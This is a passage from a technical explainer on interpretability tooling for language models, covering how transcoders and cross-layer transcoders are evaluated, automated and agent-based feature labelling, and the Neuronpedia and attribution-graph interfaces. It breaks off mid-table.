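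Jermyn and colleagues went further with what they call QK diagonalization, in which each query feature can interact only with the key feature of the same number. With 1,000 features on each side, this leaves 1,000 interactions to interpret instead of a million. They kept the SAE's L1 penalties and the penalty on inactive features, but the reconstruction target is a softmax over summed scores, which no SAE has.

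The results were weak, and it was hard to get the normalised error in the attention pattern below about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, however large the dictionary was, and adding features did not reduce the error as it does in an SAE. The induction features were at least interpretable, and some matched categories such as surnames.

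Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a single direction each for the query and key is too little to describe where a head attends. Lorsa's results suggest the same, since its reconstructions got much worse when He and colleagues gave its QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads have. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features without a learned dictionary, which avoids the training problem.

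Another option is to change the language model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, continued training models of up to 7 billion parameters until they used only about 0.4% of their attention connections, with no loss in prediction quality. This leaves fewer connections to explain and simplifies attribution with CLTs. However, the explanations apply to the retrained model, whose attention patterns may have different causes from the original's.

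## Which evaluation metrics still apply

Before attribution graphs, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations, how few features they used, and how much the language model's predictions worsened when the reconstructions replaced the original activations. These metrics still apply to transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs, but they don't measure whether a graph explains an output. To evaluate their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues created new scores and ran tests in which they changed features inside the model.

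| Metric | What it measures | Status in the successors |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Active features per token | Reused unchanged |
| Reconstruction error | Variance that the sparse model misses | Adapted, with a new target |
| Loss or KL divergence after splicing | Damage to the model's predictions | Adapted, often with every MLP replaced at once |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features can detect a concept | Reused unchanged |
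| Perturbation tests | Whether changing a feature has the expected effect | Adapted |
| Replacement score, completeness score, path length | How much a graph explains, and in how many steps | Rebuilt |

### Reconstruction error, L0 and spliced loss

The usual form of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2}$$

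The sums run over many tokens, and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a model that always predicts the average scores 1. For an SAE, $\mathbf{y}$ is the SAE's own input. For a transcoder, it is an MLP output that the transcoder doesn't receive as input, so an SAE with a lower error than a transcoder is not necessarily better.

L0 needs similar caution because a CLT's L0 covers the whole model, while an SAE's covers a single layer. A CLT with 10 active features in each of 36 layers has an L0 of 360. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had an L0 of 88 and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 235 and 21.7%.

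Splicing means replacing the real activations with the reconstruction, running the rest of the language model, and checking its predictions. Researchers compare the prediction loss before and after, or calculate the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities $q$ are from the original ones $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A simpler measure is top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the spliced model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.09.

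Splicing in a whole replacement model is a harder test than splicing in one SAE, because errors in early layers change the inputs to later transcoders. In this test, the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model matched the original model's next token on 50% of prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Larger CLTs matched more often, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders.

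Agreement figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts that test how models handle stored memories, so the figure does not show that its transcoders are twice as good as Anthropic's. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. The unmodified base model already agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8% of tokens, because many tokens are easy to predict. Adapters with about 10 active features raised this to 90.8%, close to the 91.5% from fine-tuning the MLPs directly.

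The test also works outside language models. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs it studied in an image generator and compared the pictures with the original model's for 512 prompts. The replacement model kept the composition, object placement and general style, but got textures, small objects and sharp edges wrong.

### Scores for a whole graph

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens and not at error nodes. In the small graph with features F1 and F2, it was 0.65. The completeness score instead looks at each node's immediate inputs:

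$$C=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from error nodes, and $w_t$ is the node's influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1.

| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Total | 2.25 | | 1.9 |

The completeness score is 1.9 / 2.25, or about 0.84. It is higher than the replacement score because an error lowers only the score of the node it feeds, while in the replacement score the error that feeds F2 also counts against the output.

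The average path length is the mean number of steps from the input tokens to the output, with each path weighted by its strength. The small graph has a two-step path through F1 with strength 0.2 and a three-step path through F1 and F2 with strength 0.45, so its average is (2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.45) / 0.65, or about 2.7 steps.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for two graphs of the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

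| Sparse model, 10 million features | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two graphs lose about the same share to errors at each step. Paths in the per-layer graph probably have more steps, as they did on the Copenhagen prompt, so they lose more in total. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%.

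Per-layer graphs need long chains partly because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so the model has to keep rewriting old information to stop newer information from outweighing it. Per-layer transcoders need a feature for each rewrite, and the trace ends wherever one is missing.

The CLT's shorter paths also make the scores less reliable as a measure of faithfulness. Lange and colleagues found that the CLT skipped a real step in their Boolean model, a fault that can raise the replacement score and so look like an improvement.

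Scores from different projects are also hard to compare. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, well above those in Anthropic's example, but the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ. GPT-2 has an unusually large activation vector at the first token, which distorted the scores until Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and left that token out of the calculation.

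On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, the same two scores can apply to a subgraph that a user selects. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines this version of completeness as the share of input from the features the user has grouped, so leaving out a relevant feature lowers it. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score their simplified diagrams, which omit necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a math problem".

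"Completeness" has another meaning in older work on circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that, in this older sense, a circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour. An attribution graph can have a completeness score near 1 and still be incomplete in this sense, for example because it omits the computations that determine where attention heads attend.

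### When a lower error does not give a better graph

Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score are highly correlated among sparse models of the same design, so reconstruction error is useful for tuning a given design. The relationship changes between designs. For example, skip transcoders for GPT-2 reconstructed better but did not improve the attribution graphs.

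The linear path affects reconstruction error and the replacement score differently. If the path correctly supplies 4 units of an MLP's output, 1 from earlier features and 3 from earlier reconstruction errors, all 4 units reduce the reconstruction error. In the graph, the 3 units from earlier errors lead back to error nodes and lower the replacement score.

On Llama 3.2 1B, as on GPT-2, skip transcoders had worse replacement scores than plain transcoders with the same reconstruction error. But on Llama their reconstruction errors were so much lower that they did better overall than plain transcoders, though still worse than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A result about skip paths on GPT-2 may therefore not hold for other models.

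Better predictions do not guarantee a better graph. Fine-tuning skip transcoders on the language model's predictions lowered the KL divergence but also lowered the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues thought giving reconstruction more weight might have helped. The mismatch may arise because errors in different layers can cancel. Two errors that push the output in opposite directions can leave the prediction unchanged, but the replacement score uses absolute values, so it counts both.

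*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* found that adapters trained without one term of the loss still matched the model's internal activations closely, but KL divergence rose substantially when only some layers used them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, MLP neurons with a small trained correction had lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite much higher reconstruction error.

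Small differences in reconstruction error are a poor guide to which graphs will be more complete. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared three kinds of SAE on 300 conversations. A nested design had slightly higher error than an ordinary per-token SAE (0.167 against 0.162), but it had the highest replacement and completeness scores at every conversation length. The results also show that these two scores work for graphs built from SAEs.

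### Perturbation experiments

Even a replacement score of 1 would not prove that the language model works the way the graph describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism: an explanation of mouse biology applies to humans only if the two species are alike in the relevant way. Researchers therefore change a feature's contribution inside the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

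In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested a graph for Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph had a group of Texas features between Dallas and the answer. They multiplied the activations of those features by −4 and added California features at 10 times their original value. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 0.44, to "Sacramento", at 0.30, and the probability of "Austin" dropped to 0.09.

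Intervening on a feature is more complicated for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) than for an SAE, because each CLT feature writes to many layers. If a feature's output in layer 2 normally causes part of what the model writes in layer 3, adding the feature's decoder vectors in both layers counts the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally after that. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range, which includes their knock-on effects but lets reconstruction errors build up.

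Some successes in these experiments are almost automatic. When attention patterns are frozen, fixed weights determine one feature's direct effect on another, so suppressing the first will change the second in the predicted direction. If the graph has a path from A to B to C, the effect on C is the informative result of suppressing A. Direct effects probably contribute to the rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and the effects of removing features.

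The addition problem 36 + 59 is a harder test. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but did not predict the exact answer.

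The researchers also have a lot of freedom in setting up these tests. They often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its activation to change the output, and they usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They think they need such strong changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A successful experiment is therefore good evidence that a group of features matters, but weaker evidence for the strength of any particular edge.

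A broader test compares how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues added a random direction, added a feature's encoder vector or altered an earlier feature, then measured how the activations shifted in later layers, with attention patterns frozen in both models. One layer after the change, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over the following layers, affecting the size of the shifts much more than their direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible.

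Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes about as well as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster over several layers. Larger dictionaries had better reconstruction and replacement scores, but they predicted direction slightly worse and made larger errors in size. Predictions about nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than predictions about distant ones, and a bigger CLT does not fix this.

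*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests faithfulness one layer at a time by comparing Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoders' agreement with the real MLPs came mostly from features that closely copy a single neuron.

### Benchmarks with and without known answers

Benchmark suites such as SAEBench combine reconstruction measures with tests of how useful the features are. Sparse probing, a common test, checks whether a classifier that uses only a few features can detect a concept. The test works on transcoders without modification, but a high score does not mean that any feature represents the concept.

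*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ran such a test on 1,500 two-word phrases. MLP neurons scored 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in the text that activated the chosen neurons most, almost none of them were active on the right phrase. Transcoder features were active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases.

If a model's true features are known, we can check directly whether a transcoder or an SAE has found them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on such a model. The SAE had the easier task, because it receives the activations it has to reproduce. The transcoder still had the lower error, 0.01 against 0.038, and its decoder vectors were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465. The ranking was the same for two sparsity levels and two other SAE training methods. SynthSAEBench, which Neuronpedia announced as an addition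 to SAELens, tests SAEs in the same way, using 16,000 artificial features.

For circuits, Tracr provides artificial transformers with known mechanisms, and the MIB benchmark uses both artificial and ordinary language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that comparing two circuits' components cannot replace testing their behaviour, because circuits that share many components can still differ in how well they reproduce the model.

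## Labelling features with examples and language models

Even a graph with a high replacement score can't be read until someone works out what the feature at each node means. A CLT can have millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers use a pipeline that collects text on which a feature is active, has a language model write a short explanation, and scores the explanation by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. OpenAI researchers built this pipeline for single neurons in 2023. Other groups have since applied it to SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs with few changes, but it works less well for features whose role is to affect the output or carry out an intermediate step in a computation.

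### From neurons to SAE features

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and summarised the pattern. To check the summary, the researchers gave GPT-4 the summary and a passage, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the simulation score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 if the explanation doesn't help.

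The method needs only tokens and their activations, so Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues could both apply it to SAE features without modification. But simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually tested each explanation on only a few passages, and too many of these were the ones that activated the feature most strongly. Such a test shows little about how well the explanation works on text where the feature is inactive, which is nearly all text.

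Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the pipeline cheaper and released it as an open-source library, Delphi. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens through the model being studied, picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, and marks the active tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then writes an explanation of the feature from these excerpts. One feature was active on words such as "return", "retreat" and "regression", and Llama described it as responding to verbs and prepositions of movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal.

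If the model sees only the strongest activations, it writes a narrow explanation that rarely matches text where the feature is inactive but misses many weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activations give broader explanations, some of them too vague to be useful. Some features also activate too rarely to provide enough excerpts. In one SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and half of those were never active. This was partly because Delphi used passages of 256 tokens. With the 1,024-token passages used in training, only 5% of features were never active.

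Delphi's larger change is to the scoring. Instead of predicting an exact activation for every token, the scoring model only has to tell text on which the feature is active from text on which it is not. The table gives the cost of scoring with Llama 3.1 70B on 100 excerpts per feature, and the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations:

| Method | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
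|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Check whether the explanation makes active excerpts easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compare vectors for the explanation and the excerpt | about $50 | 0.32 |

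Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. For example, an explanation that names the right word but omits the context it must appear in can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

Checking explanations costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing them costs $200 per million features. That looks low, since 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature would cost about $440 per million at the prices used for their scoring table. Checking the explanations by detection would cost about $5,900 per million, so most later studies score only a few hundred features.

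### Transcoder features score higher than SAE features

Delphi was reused unchanged for transcoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared SAEs trained on MLP outputs with transcoders and skip transcoders for the same layers. All of them used TopK and trained on 8 billion tokens. For each sparse model, Delphi scored about 500 features by fuzzing and detection, with 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per feature, and 50 features by simulation. These are the results with 32 active features per token:

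| Model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE | Simulation, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.9% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 75.8% | 79.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

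Random guessing would score about 50% on fuzzing and detection. Explanations of transcoder features stayed accurate at lower activations and produced fewer false positives.

Most of the gain in scores came from predicting the MLP's output instead of reconstructing it. On Pythia 160M, the only model with scores for plain transcoders, they scored 85.4% on fuzzing and 78.7% on detection, close to the skip transcoders' scores. The skip path mainly helped the language model's predictions. Splicing in the skip transcoder raised the prediction loss by 0.73%, compared with 1.23% for the plain transcoder and 1.10% for the SAE.

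The paper recommends replacing SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders, and the scores support this for models of up to 2 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because the gap was only about 4 percentage points on Gemma, and in the 2024 tests SAEs on the residual stream had scored slightly better than SAEs on MLP outputs. The scores also cover only the text that activates a transcoder feature, not the output the feature writes.

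Researchers have also used this pipeline on crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken used Delphi on crosscoder features and counted a feature as interpretable if its detection score was at least 0.8. Their test mixed the 10 excerpts that activated the feature most strongly with 10 random ones, which is easier than Delphi's usual mix of strong and weak activations. The labelling prompt in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* opens with the same sentence as Delphi's and still uses the word "neuron" for the feature.

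### The contrastive and sort tests

Anthropic introduced two other tests for SAEs in the August 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. In both, the judge, Claude 3 Haiku, predicts directly from examples of text that activate a feature instead of from a written explanation, so a badly worded label cannot lower the score.

Researchers designed the contrastive test because features are often inconsistent. For example, a feature that seems to stand for flowers may be active on a description of one flower but not another. To measure how often this happens, the test starts with a long list of concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and the number 7. For each concept, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept. The test uses features that are active on exactly one of the two sentences, and the judge has to pick which sentence. One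 version of the score gives more weight to strong activations.

In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples for two features and one further example, and decides which feature the further example belongs to. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, its strongest examples are a poor guide to the rest. The test can also show whether two closely related features are distinguishable. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time on either test.

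Ameisen and colleagues applied both tests to their CLTs, the smallest of which had 300,000 features. Both scores rose with dictionary size. CLTs scored higher than per-layer transcoders, and both scored well above neurons.

Larger CLTs scored higher, but they also trained for longer, so the effects of size and training can't be separated. Anthropic also chose these scores in 2024 by checking which ones improved as training loss fell in SAEs with more features or more training, so the scores are likely to favour larger dictionaries. This bias is less of a concern when comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders.

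The sort test was still in use in October 2026, when *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied it to transcoder features and neurons with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. One version showed the judge the 10 strongest examples, and another showed it 10 drawn from the whole range of activations.

### Where examples mislead

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels for their attribution graphs but generally found human labels more reliable, though they give no figures. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a human's. Both findings can be true because the scores measure how well an explanation separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, while a label in a graph has to describe what the feature contributes on one prompt.

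Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of feature easy to label. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often promote a particular next word, so the researchers call the late ones "say X" features. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and to label them the researchers also had to look at the tokens each one promotes or suppresses and the other features it connects to.

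Even a "say X" feature can be hard to label from examples alone. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it share no simple pattern except that such words are likely to come next, and its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. For cases like this they devised intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that a scoring model assigns to the explanation. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A few later pipelines, including the one in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, add the tokens a feature promotes to the labelling prompt.

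The right label can also depend on the prompt. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped a feature with others for Michael Jordan even though it is more active on the word "synergy". A label based on its strongest examples would have been useless for this graph.

Researchers can see how often such mistakes happen in addition, because they can check a label against every input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activation of each Claude 3.5 Haiku feature at the equals sign for all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, using a grid with one number on each axis. These operand plots describe a feature completely within this set of problems.

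The plots exposed many errors in the labels that the researchers had written from text examples alone. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers thought it represented sums ending in 5, because the answers that followed all ended in 5. On the grid, a feature for sums ending in 5 would cover 1,000 problems in diagonal lines, but only 200 problems have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers also confused features for approximate sums that differed in precision.

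Detection scoring would probably not have caught the first mistake, because the label "sums ending in 5" fits every example that activates the feature and does not fit ordinary text. Only a near miss such as 7 + 8, which fits the label but does not activate the feature, shows that the label is too broad, and random text would hardly ever contain one.

The distinction matters because a feature cannot recognise all sums ending in 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input is a constant plus a separate contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, whose sums do not end in 5. Features for particular pairs of digits provide the necessary intermediate step, which the wrong label hides. Ameisen and colleagues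 expect worse confusion where nobody can list all the inputs, such as with the dozens of similar features involved in refusing a request.

### Labels from weights and a pipeline for CLTs

Researchers can label some features without examples. Dunefsky and colleagues recognised a feature for European surnames from a transcoder's weights, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) later automated this approach with a method called WeightLens. It uses a feature's weights to predict which tokens activate it, then describes the feature by the predicted tokens that do. This worked for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in a Llama model. In the Gemma and Llama models, such features were less common in the middle layers.

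Another approach has the language model explain its own features. Anthropic tested this in 2024 by inserting a feature's decoder vector in place of X in "The meaning of the word X is" and letting the model finish the sentence. It worked for simple early-layer features such as one for "big", but for a feature that responds to "sheet" in the context of spreadsheets, Claude 3 Sonnet described a thin, flat piece of material. The method succeeded less often on larger models.

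Most CLT features therefore still need the example pipeline. The inherited tools covered separate parts of it, with Delphi for explanations and other programs for display. Draye and colleagues considered them too fragmented for millions of features, so they rebuilt the workflow for CLT-Forge as a single pass over the text. Each worker process holds the encoder vectors of some features and computes their activations over, for example, 10 million tokens. It keeps a running list of the strongest examples in GPU memory instead of storing every activation. During the same pass it summarizes each feature, optionally with information such as the language of the text, and it can then turn the summaries into prompts for a language model. Each worker writes to its own database, and the program merges the databases at the end to avoid creating millions of small files.

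Draye and colleagues do not describe a scoring step. Scoring the roughly one million features of their Llama CLT by detection would cost about $6,200 at Delphi's 2024 prices.

### Agents that test their own labels

Work in 2026 has tried to fix the weaknesses of labels written in one attempt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey from October, treats a description as a hypothesis, tested mainly by whether it separates the intended property from alternatives. That requires deliberately difficult inputs, like 7 + 8 in the addition example.

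The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes a hypothesis about an SAE feature, tests it and refines it. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), keeps three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and how the two are related. It tests the first by writing new text and the second by intervening on the feature. When a revision works, it saves the approach as a skill for later features. DAFI's hypotheses cover a feature's effect on the output, which example-based labels miss, but both agents work on SAE features one at a time.

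### Labelling whole graphs

Besides labelling each feature in a graph, researchers sort the features into supernodes, groups that play a similar role on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) still relied on human experts for the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reduces this work by grouping features according to how they respond to related prompts written by a language model.

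In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for graphs made of MLP neurons. They argue that top examples and promoted tokens show too little of the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. *ADAG* instead records how much each input token contributed to a neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then clusters neurons with similar records, and language models write and score the descriptions.

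For eight groups that people had identified on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an expert's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.779 on average and the language model's scored 0.774. For descriptions of effects on the output, the expert scored 0.648 and the language model 0.812. The comparison is biased towards the language model, because Arora and colleagues used the best of its 20 attempts as judged by the same score. Interventions give some independent support for the labels. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group that ADAG had labelled as the first token of a capital city, the top answer of the model being studied changed from "Austin" to "Texas".

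In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method on Gemma 2 2B and its transcoders. GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to those groups, and merges or drops groups. They instruct GPT-5 mini to keep features that represent a concept separate from features that lead the model to say it. Annotating a graph costs about 5 to 60 cents.

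They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a description of a group, a language model had to pick out the one feature among ten that belonged to it, and then the five texts among ten that activate the group's features:

| Grouping | Correct features | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
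| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The first score favors the pipeline because the pipeline groups features by their descriptions, and the test uses the same kind of information. A person may group two features because they do the same job on the prompt, even if their descriptions differ. The second score is a fairer comparison, and the pipeline's groups and the human-made groups scored about the same on it.

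The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another model choose 10 for people to read, two of which were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt does not mention water. Further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

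The pipeline does not account for which token and layer a feature belongs to or how features influence one another. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

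## Feature dashboards, Neuronpedia and the graph interface

A feature's label is only a few words long and may be wrong. To check it, a researcher opens the feature's dashboard, a page of evidence about that feature. Researchers designed dashboards for SAEs, and the attribution graph interface includes one almost unchanged. The rest of the interface is new, because a dashboard does not show how features affect one another.

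### What a dashboard shows

A program fills the dashboard by running the language model and the SAE over a large body of text and recording when each feature is active. The main part of the dashboard is a list of excerpts with the active tokens highlighted. Hanna and colleagues reproduce the dashboard of a feature that seems to respond to the end of a plural subject, just before the model predicts a verb.

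A histogram shows how often each activation strength occurs, which matters because weak activations are often less consistent than strong ones. In the one-layer model Anthropic studied in 2023, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which one feature had an activation above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Dashboards therefore usually include excerpts from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest.

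The page also lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The program computes these lists without using any text, by multiplying the feature's decoder vector by the weights that turn the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. A transcoder's decoder vectors also write to the residual stream, so the same calculation works for them.

### From Anthropic's browser to Neuronpedia

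Anthropic published a browser for the one-layer model's SAE features in October 2023. The browser showed how removing a feature changed the model's predictions, and a second page listed all the features active on a given text.

Callum McDougall wrote an open-source version, sae-vis. The *sae-vis announcement post* describes two views. One shows a single feature, like Anthropic's, and the other ranks the features active on a prompt that the user supplies. Like an attribution graph, the second view starts from a prompt, but it doesn't show connections between the features. In a comment on the post, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the library had saved them from writing their own.

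Decode Research then adapted sae-vis to produce dashboards in large numbers. Its version, *SAEDashboard* (2024), now has options for transcoders, skip transcoders and CLTs. For a CLT, the program may first have to normalise each layer's inputs, and it displays the features of only one layer at a time.

Neuronpedia let people view dashboards without running any code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. As Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), the site became a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. The game served only one research question, so in early 2024 Lin dropped it and, with direction from Joseph Bloom, turned the site into a platform for SAE researchers.

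*Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes feature pages built from sae-vis and a database of examples. Neuronpedia added a box where users can type new text and see whether the feature activates. The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, and the box lets users test cases those examples don't cover.

When Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, the site's public data covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features and other units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. The data took up over 4 terabytes, and by 2026 the site had more than 5.

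### The graph interface on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues designed the graph interface, and circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia both use it. It has four panes:

| Pane | What it shows | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The nodes that remain after pruning, with a control for keeping more or fewer | New |
| Connections | The nodes that most affect the selected node, and those it most affects | New |
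| Feature | Text examples, promoted and suppressed tokens, summary statistics and a space for a label | The old dashboard, with the label added |
| Subgraph | The nodes that the user has pinned, and the groups they belong to | New |

Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". In the graph pane for this prompt, the tokens run along the bottom and the possible outputs are at the top. Each feature node stands for one feature on one token, and its height shows the feature's layer.

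A user might start by clicking on the "Austin" output. The connections pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it, and clicking on one shows its inputs. In this way Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas, which lead to features for saying "Austin". They also found paths that go directly from Dallas to Austin.

The feature pane helps the user decide what each node means. One feature in Gemma's layer 21 promotes the names of cities. An older labelling method that used only text examples described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) also gave the labelling model the promoted tokens and asked for a short answer, and the label became "cities". Lin shortened the labels partly because the graph interface, where users read them by hovering over a node, was crowded.

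To build a subgraph, the user pins the important nodes and groups the ones that do the same job. Hanna and colleagues published a subgraph for a reworded prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They pinned the output, three input words and 22 feature nodes, and put 19 of the feature nodes into five groups:

| Group | Token | Feature nodes | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | capital | 5 | 1 to 15 |
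| state | state | 2 | 0 and 6 |
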